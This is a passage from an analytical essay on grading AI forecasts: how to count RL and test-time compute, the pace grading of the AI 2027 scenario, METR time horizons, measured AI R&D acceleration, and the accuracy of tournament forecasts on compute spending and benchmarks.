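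Ord then compared the returns to reinforcement learning and test-time compute, using two charts OpenAI published with o1 that plot its score on the AIME competition against each kind of compute. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, matching the gain from test-time compute would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

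Ord also compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. If 100 times the pretraining compute is worth roughly 1,000 times the test-time compute, and reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as test-time compute, then matching a GPT-sized step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Developers could afford the early gains only because they started with very little reinforcement learning. By Ord's illustrative figures, going from o1 to o3 multiplied reinforcement learning compute by ten but raised the total cost of training by only about a tenth. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, which multiplies it by 5.5.

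If Ord is right, the weights count has a serious flaw, because it adds up FLOP that contribute very different amounts of ability. Grok 4's reinforcement learning may have doubled its count while adding much less ability than doubling its pretraining would have. A forecast that names a compute threshold would then look too optimistic, because models would pass the threshold without the predicted ability.

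### Epoch AI's replies

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this. It agrees that when a model can solve a task at all, more test-time compute often works better than more reinforcement learning. It also agrees that reinforcement learning enables models to solve new tasks largely by letting them work productively for longer.

The price of reaching a given level of performance falls over time. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens cost more each, so the price of that score fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such prices generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the top of that range, a job that costs $50,000 when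 AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

Better hardware accounts for some of the fall in cost. Developers also train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones and teach models to reason in fewer words, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI acknowledges that small models trained by imitation tend to be brittle and that benchmarks may overstate their ability, so the cost of real work may be falling more slowly.

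The reply also gives reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts contain few data points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from their compute axis. In separate experiments at much smaller scale, one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as another. OpenAI also had little reason to make o1's training efficient while that training was a tiny share of the budget. These are good reasons to distrust the size of Ord's estimate, but they don't show that reinforcement learning scales as well as pretraining.

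Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to what Ord counts as the cost of progress. A task that takes a person a week should use more compute than one that takes an hour. By Redwood's reasoning, a developer is using test-time compute to gain ability only when the cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task. A grader who ignores this could give a model a large credit for test-time compute simply because it did larger tasks.

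The converted count is also too low for models that reason more efficiently. Suppose a successor to GPT-5 has the same pretraining and gets the same score with a tenth of the tokens. It is a better model, but the converted count would give it about a fifth of GPT-5's compute. A grader can avoid this by treating shorter reasoning as algorithmic progress and stating test-time compute as the amount a reference year's algorithms would need, as Cotra did for training compute.

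### The faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. Yet the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 15.5 points a year after April 2024, up from 8.3 points a year before then. A forecaster who relied on the pre-2024 rate of ECI points per tenfold increase in training compute would have badly underestimated GPT-5's score.

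Epoch AI found the change by fitting two joined straight lines to the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled versions of the data, depending on the penalty for extra complexity. The size of the speed-up is less certain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

The timing is evidence against the view that reasoning models caused the whole break. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, but the interval for the date of the break ends on 19 August. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, had already raised the record from 128.3 to 132.3 that May. The method may explain part of the mismatch, because it requires the two lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September would pull the estimated break earlier.

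Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a method that allows for jumps. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves did almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

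The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. Still, the three measures that showed faster progress focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can automatically check answers and reward correct ones, so the faster trend may not extend to work that is harder to check.

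### One more term, with limits

A rough calculation for GPT-4 and GPT-5 shows how much test-time compute can add to a forecast based on compute. Pretraining compute rose by about 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) between them. Algorithms improving 3.0x a year for 2.4 years add about 1.1 OOMs, and reasoning 30 times as long adds 1.0 by Ord's rule. The total is about 2.5 OOMs, and a forecaster who counted only pretraining compute would have captured about an eighth of it.

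The term can also keep growing. A summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If developers used all of that growth in agent capacity for longer reasoning, it would count as almost half an OOM a year under Ord's rule, about as much as algorithmic progress. In practice, much of it must have gone to serving more customers.

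Longer reasoning affects a forecast more when the forecast covers fewer OOMs of compute. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations of techniques to replace at most two or three OOMs of training compute on most tasks. Cotra's median requirement was about eleven OOMs above GPT-3, so counting that full amount would move her date two or three years earlier at the measured growth rate. Astral Codex Ten judges that the 2024 change was probably too small to show up on that scale, and doesn't list it among the main causes of her error. Aschenbrenner's forecast covers only five OOMs, so the same amount would be about half of it. He classed longer reasoning as unhobbling, so a grader who also adds it to his effective compute would count it twice.

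A compute threshold can't be precise to within a factor of three unless the forecaster specifies which compute counts. Lawmakers have run into the same problem. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 American executive order set one of 10²⁶. Ord gives the example of a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained on 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times the test-time compute. Regulators can't easily count that extra compute toward the threshold, because it depends on how someone uses the model, and the law is meant to apply to the model itself. Forecasters have an easier task because they can specify the use in advance.

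### What to write down in advance

A forecaster who ties a capability to an amount of compute should settle these points before any model gets near the line:

- Whether the claim is that the compute is necessary, sufficient or both.
- Which stages of training count, and whether a teacher model's own training is included.
- Whether the unit is raw FLOP or effective compute, with the reference year.
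- How much test-time compute the model may use on each task, in tokens or as a share of what a person would charge.
- The test, its edition and the score. The ECI's makers recalculate it, and WeirdML shows that another test can give a different answer.
- Whose compute estimate decides, and what happens if the threshold falls inside its margin of error.

The earlier claim could then be reworded as "No model whose pretraining and reinforcement learning together used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, on Epoch AI's central estimate a year after release, will score 150 on the December 2025 edition of the ECI using at most 100,000 tokens per question." GPT-5, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be a counterexample, provided its answers stayed under the token limit. There would still be a one in four chance that the compute estimate puts GPT-5 on the wrong side of the 10²⁶ threshold, so a careful grader would count it as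 strong evidence against the claim and wait for a second model before calling the matter settled.

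## Grading the AI 2027 scenario by its pace

Few forecasts are as detailed as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Published on 3 April 2025, it is a month-by-month story that runs to the end of 2027 and includes figures for revenue, computing power, test scores and the speed of research. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that take over more and more of the company's research. By March 2027 the agents outperform its best programmers, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The story is based on a forecast of how much compute the leading companies will have, and on a model that extrapolates METR's time horizons to the point where AI can replace programmers.

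Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that four years later it read like a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the period. Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, is a co-author of AI 2027. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which has since graded AI 2027.

The scenario moves faster than its authors' median forecasts. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later because they thought it could easily take much longer and could not take much less time. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

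A detailed story is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving only a 10% or 20% chance to the story's guess about which goals its AIs would acquire, and said that any single guess was unlikely to be right. Marking each detail right or wrong would therefore fail the scenario without showing whether events were heading in the direction it described. Its authors instead ask how fast real events are progressing compared with the story's timeline.

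### The pace multiplier

The pace multiplier compares two lengths of time, both counted from April 2025:

pace = months the scenario takes to reach a level ÷ months reality takes to reach it

If the scenario reaches a level in month 8 and reality reaches it in month 12, the pace is 8/12, or 0.67. A pace of 1 means reality is on schedule, and a pace above 1 means it is ahead.

If events keep unfolding at a constant pace slower than the scenario's, the delay grows over time. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as roughly one month behind. Five months of the scenario had taken about six months, a pace of 0.83. At that pace, the end of the story, 33 months in, would arrive after 40 months, so the delay would grow from one month to seven.

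The scenario is faster than Lifland, one of its authors, expected. It has the superhuman coder arriving 23 months after publication, while Lifland's median of 2030 is 57 to 69 months after, which implies 0.33 to 0.4 times the scenario's pace. A measured pace of 0.65 is therefore slower than the scenario but faster than Lifland's median.

### The first grading

In February 2026, AI Futures Project put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The table's paces for SWE-bench and valuation are calculated from the project's figures, using a straight line for the SWE-bench score.

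| Item | Scenario | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% | about 0.2 |
| 80% time horizon | a rising curve | | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly above 1 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | | | 0.17 |
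| Largest training run | larger than GPT-4.5 | probably no larger | behind, very uncertain |

The scenario forecast that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85%. The actual score was 74.5%, a gain of only 2.5 of the 13 points forecast. Respondents to the 2025 forecasting survey that Epoch AI analysed were also too optimistic about this test. OpenAI has since said that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability well, partly because of faulty test cases.

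AI 2027's time horizon forecast has two grades because the graph that Kokotajlo's team originally published contained an error. METR's measurements were rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The published graph rose faster, and against that curve the pace is 0.66. The corrected curve is the better test of the model, but the published graph is the better test of the forecast because readers could act only on what they had seen. Reporting only one grade would hide that AI 2027 was on schedule by one curve and a third behind by the other.

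The grade for research speed-up is the hardest to interpret. When the scenario came out, its authors thought AI was already speeding up AI research noticeably. METR then ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The AI 2027 team lowered its estimate for early 2025, and by the end of the year it thought AI had reached roughly the speed-up it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

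Suppose, as an invented example, that the scenario starts with AI providing a 10% speed-up and reaches 25% after ten months, while the real speed-up goes from zero to 12%. Measured from the scenario's starting point of 10%, the real speed-up has covered 2 of the 15 forecast points, a pace of 0.13. But it actually grew by 12 points, which is 0.8 of the forecast growth. Replying to criticism on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland explained that this difference in starting points is the main reason the 17% is so low. The low grade fairly reflects that AI was helping less than the scenario assumed, but it is a poor measure of how fast that help was growing.

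The group could only guess that no company's largest training run had been much larger than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI has since published measurements of how well its models predicted text before post-training. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then marked improvement from GPT-5.3 on. This supports the guess for OpenAI in 2025, although Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI took the measurements produced this pattern.

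### Why the weighting matters

The 65% figure is one of several averages. Averaging within each category of prediction and then across categories gives 58% to 66%. Without grouping, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Seven of the 15 predictions are about compute, where the scenario was mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged exactly 1.0, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 for the overall mean to be 0.75. If compute is instead one of five equally weighted categories and the other four average 0.53, the overall mean is 0.62, which is inside the group's range. The weight given to compute could therefore explain the entire gap between 65% and 75%.

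The group preferred the category average because most of its uncertainty was about what a given amount of compute would produce, and test scores and revenue are more direct evidence of that. This is the right choice for anyone asking when AI will automate programming, because companies can buy chips on schedule and still get disappointing models.

To see what the choice does to the dates, a grader can stretch the scenario from its starting point, 2025.25 in decimal years:

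real date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) ÷ pace

| Pace | AI automates programming (start of 2027 in the scenario) | Superintelligence (end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

All four rows use the same evidence from the same moment, but the first column of dates spans eleven months. In February the group also allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the start of its range from late 2027 to mid-2028 and the end from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

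### The August revision and the problem of self-grading

In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's, and used 75% to project dates. Taken at face value, this means progress sped up. At the earlier estimate of 65%, the first nine months covered 5.9 months of the scenario. At 75%, the first sixteen months covered 12. The seven months in between therefore covered about six scenario months, a pace close to 90%.

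But in August the group also changed what it graded. It dropped the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 compute predictions, left out the forecast for the largest Chinese company's compute, and split research speed-up into separate estimates for public and internal models. Removing SWE-bench, one of the worst results, raises the average, while removing compute predictions that came out well lowers it. Dropping old predictions can make sense when the question is where reality stands now, because a later measurement of the same thing replaces an earlier one. But the scenario has no later SWE-bench figure, so the group removed that miss without replacing it.

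Some predictions can't be usefully graded by pace. The scenario's mid-2026 section has China's leadership merging its AI projects and putting compute first, and the group found no sign of this. The group said its biggest error was on public attention to AI, because the survey it had chosen to measure attention showed no change, even though AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. An average pace is most informative when events follow the scenario at a different speed, and it can hide predictions where events took a different course.

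The scenario's qualitative predictions also have a mixed record. Its early 2026 section on AI automating programming held up well, as did its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind. American companies were closer to each other than predicted, with leads of at most two months instead of three to nine. In the story, OpenBrain's security could keep out criminal hacking groups. AI Futures Project doubts that the real companies have reached that standard, since AI agents can now attack them too.

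Authors who grade their own forecast choose the categories, the curve and the starting values, and each of these choices moved the AI 2027 grade by more than ten points. There is little sign that the group used these choices to raise its grade. In February it led with a figure from the harsher of its two averaging methods, and it published the spreadsheet. In August it admitted that it might have been "subconsciously biased" when choosing the inputs for its newer model. But a different team acting in equally good faith could have reported 84%. If the group had fixed the list of categories and their weights in April 2025, readers would not need to judge its motives.

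### What the scenario expected by the end of 2026

The scenario's figures for December 2026 are almost due.

| Measure | Scenario, end of 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $55 billion | Anthropic at $67 billion, OpenAI at about $50 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | About on track, according to Lifland |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9x | About 2x for overall progress at Anthropic, disputed |
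| 80% time horizon | About three working weeks | Beyond what METR can measure |

The revenue prediction has already come true, going by the third-quarter figure for Anthropic that thezvi gives in *AI #190*. Anthropic's run rate had passed $55 billion by about the end of June, so it reached a level in month 15 that the scenario predicted for month 21, a pace of 1.4. But the scenario refers only to a "leading company", and the revenue leader changed in 2026. If OpenAI is used instead, as in the February grading, revenue is close to schedule.

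The valuation is harder to check because neither company has a public share price yet. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. To get from there to $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026, the leading company's value has to double about every six months. Lifland's judgement that valuation had caught up dates from earlier in the year.

### Why METR ran out of long tasks

METR measures a model's time horizon by having it repeatedly attempt tasks that skilled people have been timed completing. It fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, measured by how long they took people. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. In 2025 METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months in the most recent part of that period.

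The method needs tasks on which the model often fails. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the data and depends on the shape of the curve METR assumed. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because a skilled person has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes, and a computer has to be able to score the result. METR's current set can measure up to about 16 hours, which Claude Mythos Preview reached in March 2026.

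Three working weeks is 120 hours, seven and a half times that 16-hour limit. The scenario's figure is also for 80% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. METR therefore cannot test the prediction with its present tasks. AI Futures Project also has more than one prediction for the end of 2026. Its 2025 model gives about three weeks, and a run of its newer model, adjusted to match the scenario's dates, gives about a year.

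Outsiders can look at other kinds of task, but the horizon they find depends heavily on which kind they choose. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside an AI company. For a model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks, that means about 320 hours on the easily checked tasks and five to eight hours on the company tasks. Greenblatt had expected the horizon on easily checked tasks to be only about four times longer than on METR's.

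OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents succeed in everyday research work. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

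A rough calculation shows why people draw opposite conclusions from these numbers. If we fit a METR-style curve to the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to over two hours, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve. Two points a month are too few to trust the exact values, but the difference in growth between the two horizons is large.

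In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the 80% figure and argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or extensions of METR's trend predict, and that the gap is widening. By the rough calculation above, the scenario's three weeks is hundreds of times longer than the real figure. Naam is right that "three weeks at 80%" would badly mislead a reader who took it as a claim about ordinary research work. But the scenario's model extended METR's benchmark, on which AI does better than at work, so his comparison counts more against the benchmark as a measure of usefulness than against the forecast of benchmark results. His objection is strongest against AI 2027's use of that benchmark to predict when companies can do without programmers.

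### Research speed-up in November

In February the speed-up of AI research was the scenario's worst item, but in November some of its authors judged that speed-up to be five months ahead of schedule.

The new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance explained perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the index of tests that Anthropic uses, the speedup was 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026).

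In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Raising 2 to the power 0.8 gives about the same number. The scenario's figure of 1.9x for the end of 2026 is for software research alone. If software normally supplies half of progress and chips the other half, software has to advance 2.4 times as fast to speed up the whole by 1.7, which is well above 1.9x. Being five months ahead in month 19 means covering 24 months of the scenario in 19, a pace of about 1.26.

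However, this result is sensitive to METR's estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other companies. With 1.4x and the same 80% share, AI speeds up overall progress by about 1.3x, which needs only a 1.6x speed-up in software. The scenario would then be slightly ahead of reality.

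METR's baseline may also have been an unusually slow period, and its index covers tasks that are easy to check. Part of the case depends on models that outsiders can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's released models could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change in the trend, but that the unreleased models rule out this reading. This probably also explains why Anthropic found no sustained doubling when it looked in September. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

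Still, METR had access that no outsider has had before, and its conclusion goes against what several informed people expected. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

### When a constant pace misleads

Stretching the whole AI 2027 scenario by one factor is exact only if reality is slower by the same proportion at every stage. In the scenario, progress accelerates because AI that helps with research makes the next AI arrive sooner. If that feedback starts late but then runs at full strength, the last stages take no longer than they do in the scenario, and the stretched end date is too late. If compute and staff grow more slowly than the scenario assumes, the stretched end date is too early.

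AI Futures Project's August update replaces the constant pace with a simple model of feedback, in which AI's speed-up of programmers, minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that the speed-up was 2x at the time, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI once the speed-up reaches 20x. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The constant pace of 0.75 had given mid-2027. Kokotajlo had already moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

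METR's estimate brings the dates forward by an amount that depends on how quickly the acceleration arose. Lifland and colleagues considered a case in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026 and 1.7x in November. The table projects the part of the speedup above 1x forward for another year at the same growth rate, then repeats the projection with a higher figure for May.

| Speed-up in May 2026 | In November 2026 | In November 2027 | Progress in that year, in months at the old pace |
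|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x (no further growth) | 1.7x | 1.7x | 20 |
| 1.4x | 1.7x | 3.1x | 27 |
| 1.2x | 1.7x | 9.6x | 50 |

Nobody measured the figure for May precisely, and changing it from 1.4x to 1.2x nearly doubles the progress expected over the following year. Cotra (2026) makes the general point in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra now works at METR but did not work on the report. Compounding could stop sooner if researchers run short of chips, data or ideas. METR saw no clear obstacle for the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the project.

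Lifland and colleagues now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their simple extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. But the full model had already failed its most recent test. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the fastest of the group's, gave a 1.7x speed-up by November less than a 4% chance. The model needs repair before anyone relies on its dates, and the group has not settled what went wrong.

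In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to a single report. Part of the disagreement may never be resolved, because since August the group has forecast only what happens if development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow development, a late arrival won't count against the forecast.

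## Comparing the record on spending and compute with the record on capability

In early 2026, the compute predictions in *AI 2027* were mostly on schedule, while its predictions of test scores were running late. The clusters and investment totals that Aschenbrenner predicted also arrived about on time, and Cotra's estimate of the largest training run of 2025 was close. These results support a common claim that scaling forecasters are good at predicting AI spending and compute, and worse at predicting capability. But all three forecasts come from people who took scaling seriously, so the claim also needs testing on forecasts by people who did not.

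### The 2022 tournament

The best outside test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. They debated in teams and, on many questions, gave 5th and 95th percentile forecasts as well as a median. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

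The median superforecaster predicted that the compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, with a 95th percentile of $70 million. The experts' median was $60 million, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

Hadshar collects the teams' reasons. Teams that expected low spending argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, that big companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. They mostly multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Those that expected high spending started from company budgets or past mega-projects and assumed that AI spending would quickly rise towards those levels. Cotra had used the second method in 2020. She noted that the relevant companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, and thought several would be willing to spend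 a few hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. If it cost about $50 million, as Epoch AI estimated in 2023, the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 was already too low when they submitted it. They had no way to know this because OpenAI had not announced the model.

### What the largest run of 2024 cost

Grading the $35 million figure requires deciding what to count as the cost of a training run, and the result for a single model can vary twentyfold depending on that choice.

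*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts the cost of a training run as the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. It assumes that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones come out. If a company buys $800 million of hardware and starts a 95-day run a year later, the hardware is worth about $580 million at the start and loses about 8% of that during the run, or about $48 million. The paper's estimate for GPT-4 is close to this example.

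| What the grader counts for GPT-4 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Value the hardware lost during the final run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Renting the hardware on a long contract | about $60 million |
| Renting it at cloud prices | over $78 million |
| The whole project | about $500 million |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

The second and fourth figures come from *Report on frontier model training*, and the third is a Stanford University estimate published by Voronoi. The tournament question was about compute for one experiment, so only the first three rows are candidates.

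The next table applies two of these rules to the most expensive models released by the end of 2024. The first cost column is from Epoch AI and the second is from Nanabianca's *Charted*. *Charted* does not explain its method, but its figure for GPT-4 matches the Stanford estimate.

| Model | Value lost plus electricity | Probably cloud prices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | $40 million | $79 million |
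| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) | $30 million | $192 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | $50 million | $170 million |
| Grok-2 (August 2024) | $30 million | $107 million |

Cottier and colleagues think cloud prices overstate the cost for developers that own their chips or rent them on private terms, as most leading developers do. By their method, Llama 3.1 was the most expensive released model, at $50 million. Against that figure, the superforecasters' median was 30% too low and the experts' was 20% too high, so both did well.

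However, the tournament's rules also counted unreleased models. Orion's disappointing results were reported in autumn 2024, months before OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5, so most of its training must have happened that year. Its estimated cost of about $400 million is probably the best answer to the institute's question. By that figure, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of 11 and the experts by a factor of nearly seven.

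Metaculus forecasters did better on a similar question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following years*. One of the years resolved at $178 million. The community median was about $128 million, and the result fell within the middle half of the forecasts. Their task may have been easier, since Metaculus lets people update their forecasts until a question closes.

The tournament's forecasts were less accurate on growth than on the starting level. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* infers from the superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 that they expected spending on the largest run to grow by 6% to 11% a year. Cottier and colleagues found that such spending had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At 11% growth, the superforecasters' $35 million for 2024 becomes $39 million in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million that year, and it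 got the same figure whether it used rental prices or hardware depreciation.

Superforecasters also underestimated the other two inputs they were asked about. By 2023 a dollar already bought more compute than the top of their 90% range for 2024, partly because the question used retail chip prices, which large companies don't pay. They expected the compute needed for a fixed image recognition result to halve every 1.6 years, while Epoch AI measured a historical halving time of nine months. Their forecast for that input was still closer than Cotra's, though she was forecasting progress on a harder target.

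### Test scores in the tournament

The same people also forecast four AI results that have since occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
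| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In each row, the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this is valid only if the results were independent, and they were not, because better language models produced all of them. If the four results count as one event, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1.

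Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress but were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and it cost $7.50. The experts were even more optimistic on both. Over all 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate.

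The tournament therefore does not support the claim that inputs are easier to forecast than capability. If Orion counts, or if cloud prices are the right measure, the cost of the largest run was above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so they gave a cost that high less than a 5% chance. They gave the test results a 9.7% chance on average. They did better on spending than on test scores only under the rule that excludes unreleased models and values hardware by depreciation.

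### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people through X and its newsletter to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and most of those who worked in AI had done so for five years or less.

The last column divides the gain the median respondent expected by the actual gain, so 100% is a perfect forecast and lower figures mean progress was faster than expected. The starting scores include OpenAI's o3, which came out around the time of the survey.

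| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result | Share of the real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
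| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

Two of the five forecasts of test scores were almost exact. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so short-term accuracy was not evidence of whose long-term view was better.

Revenue was the largest underestimate, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. The $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Respondents expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would give $21.8 billion starting from $6.4 billion. The starting figure therefore explains nearly half the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year and many respondents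 had assumed two- to threefold.

Revenue also doesn't count as an input here, because it reflects how much customers value AI rather than what developers spend to build it. The survey didn't ask about training compute or investment. It does show that people who follow AI closely can forecast test scores well a year ahead, but they were worse at forecasting AI's effects outside the laboratory. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* also overestimated public attention.

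### A compute trend that did not last

An early forecast of inputs was far too high. In 2018 OpenAI published an influential analysis of compute in the largest training runs. Hadshar gives the doubling time it found as 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, and reports that later work with more data found a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year.

The difference compounds quickly. AlphaStar used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2019. Growth at the 2018 rate until July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, would have given:

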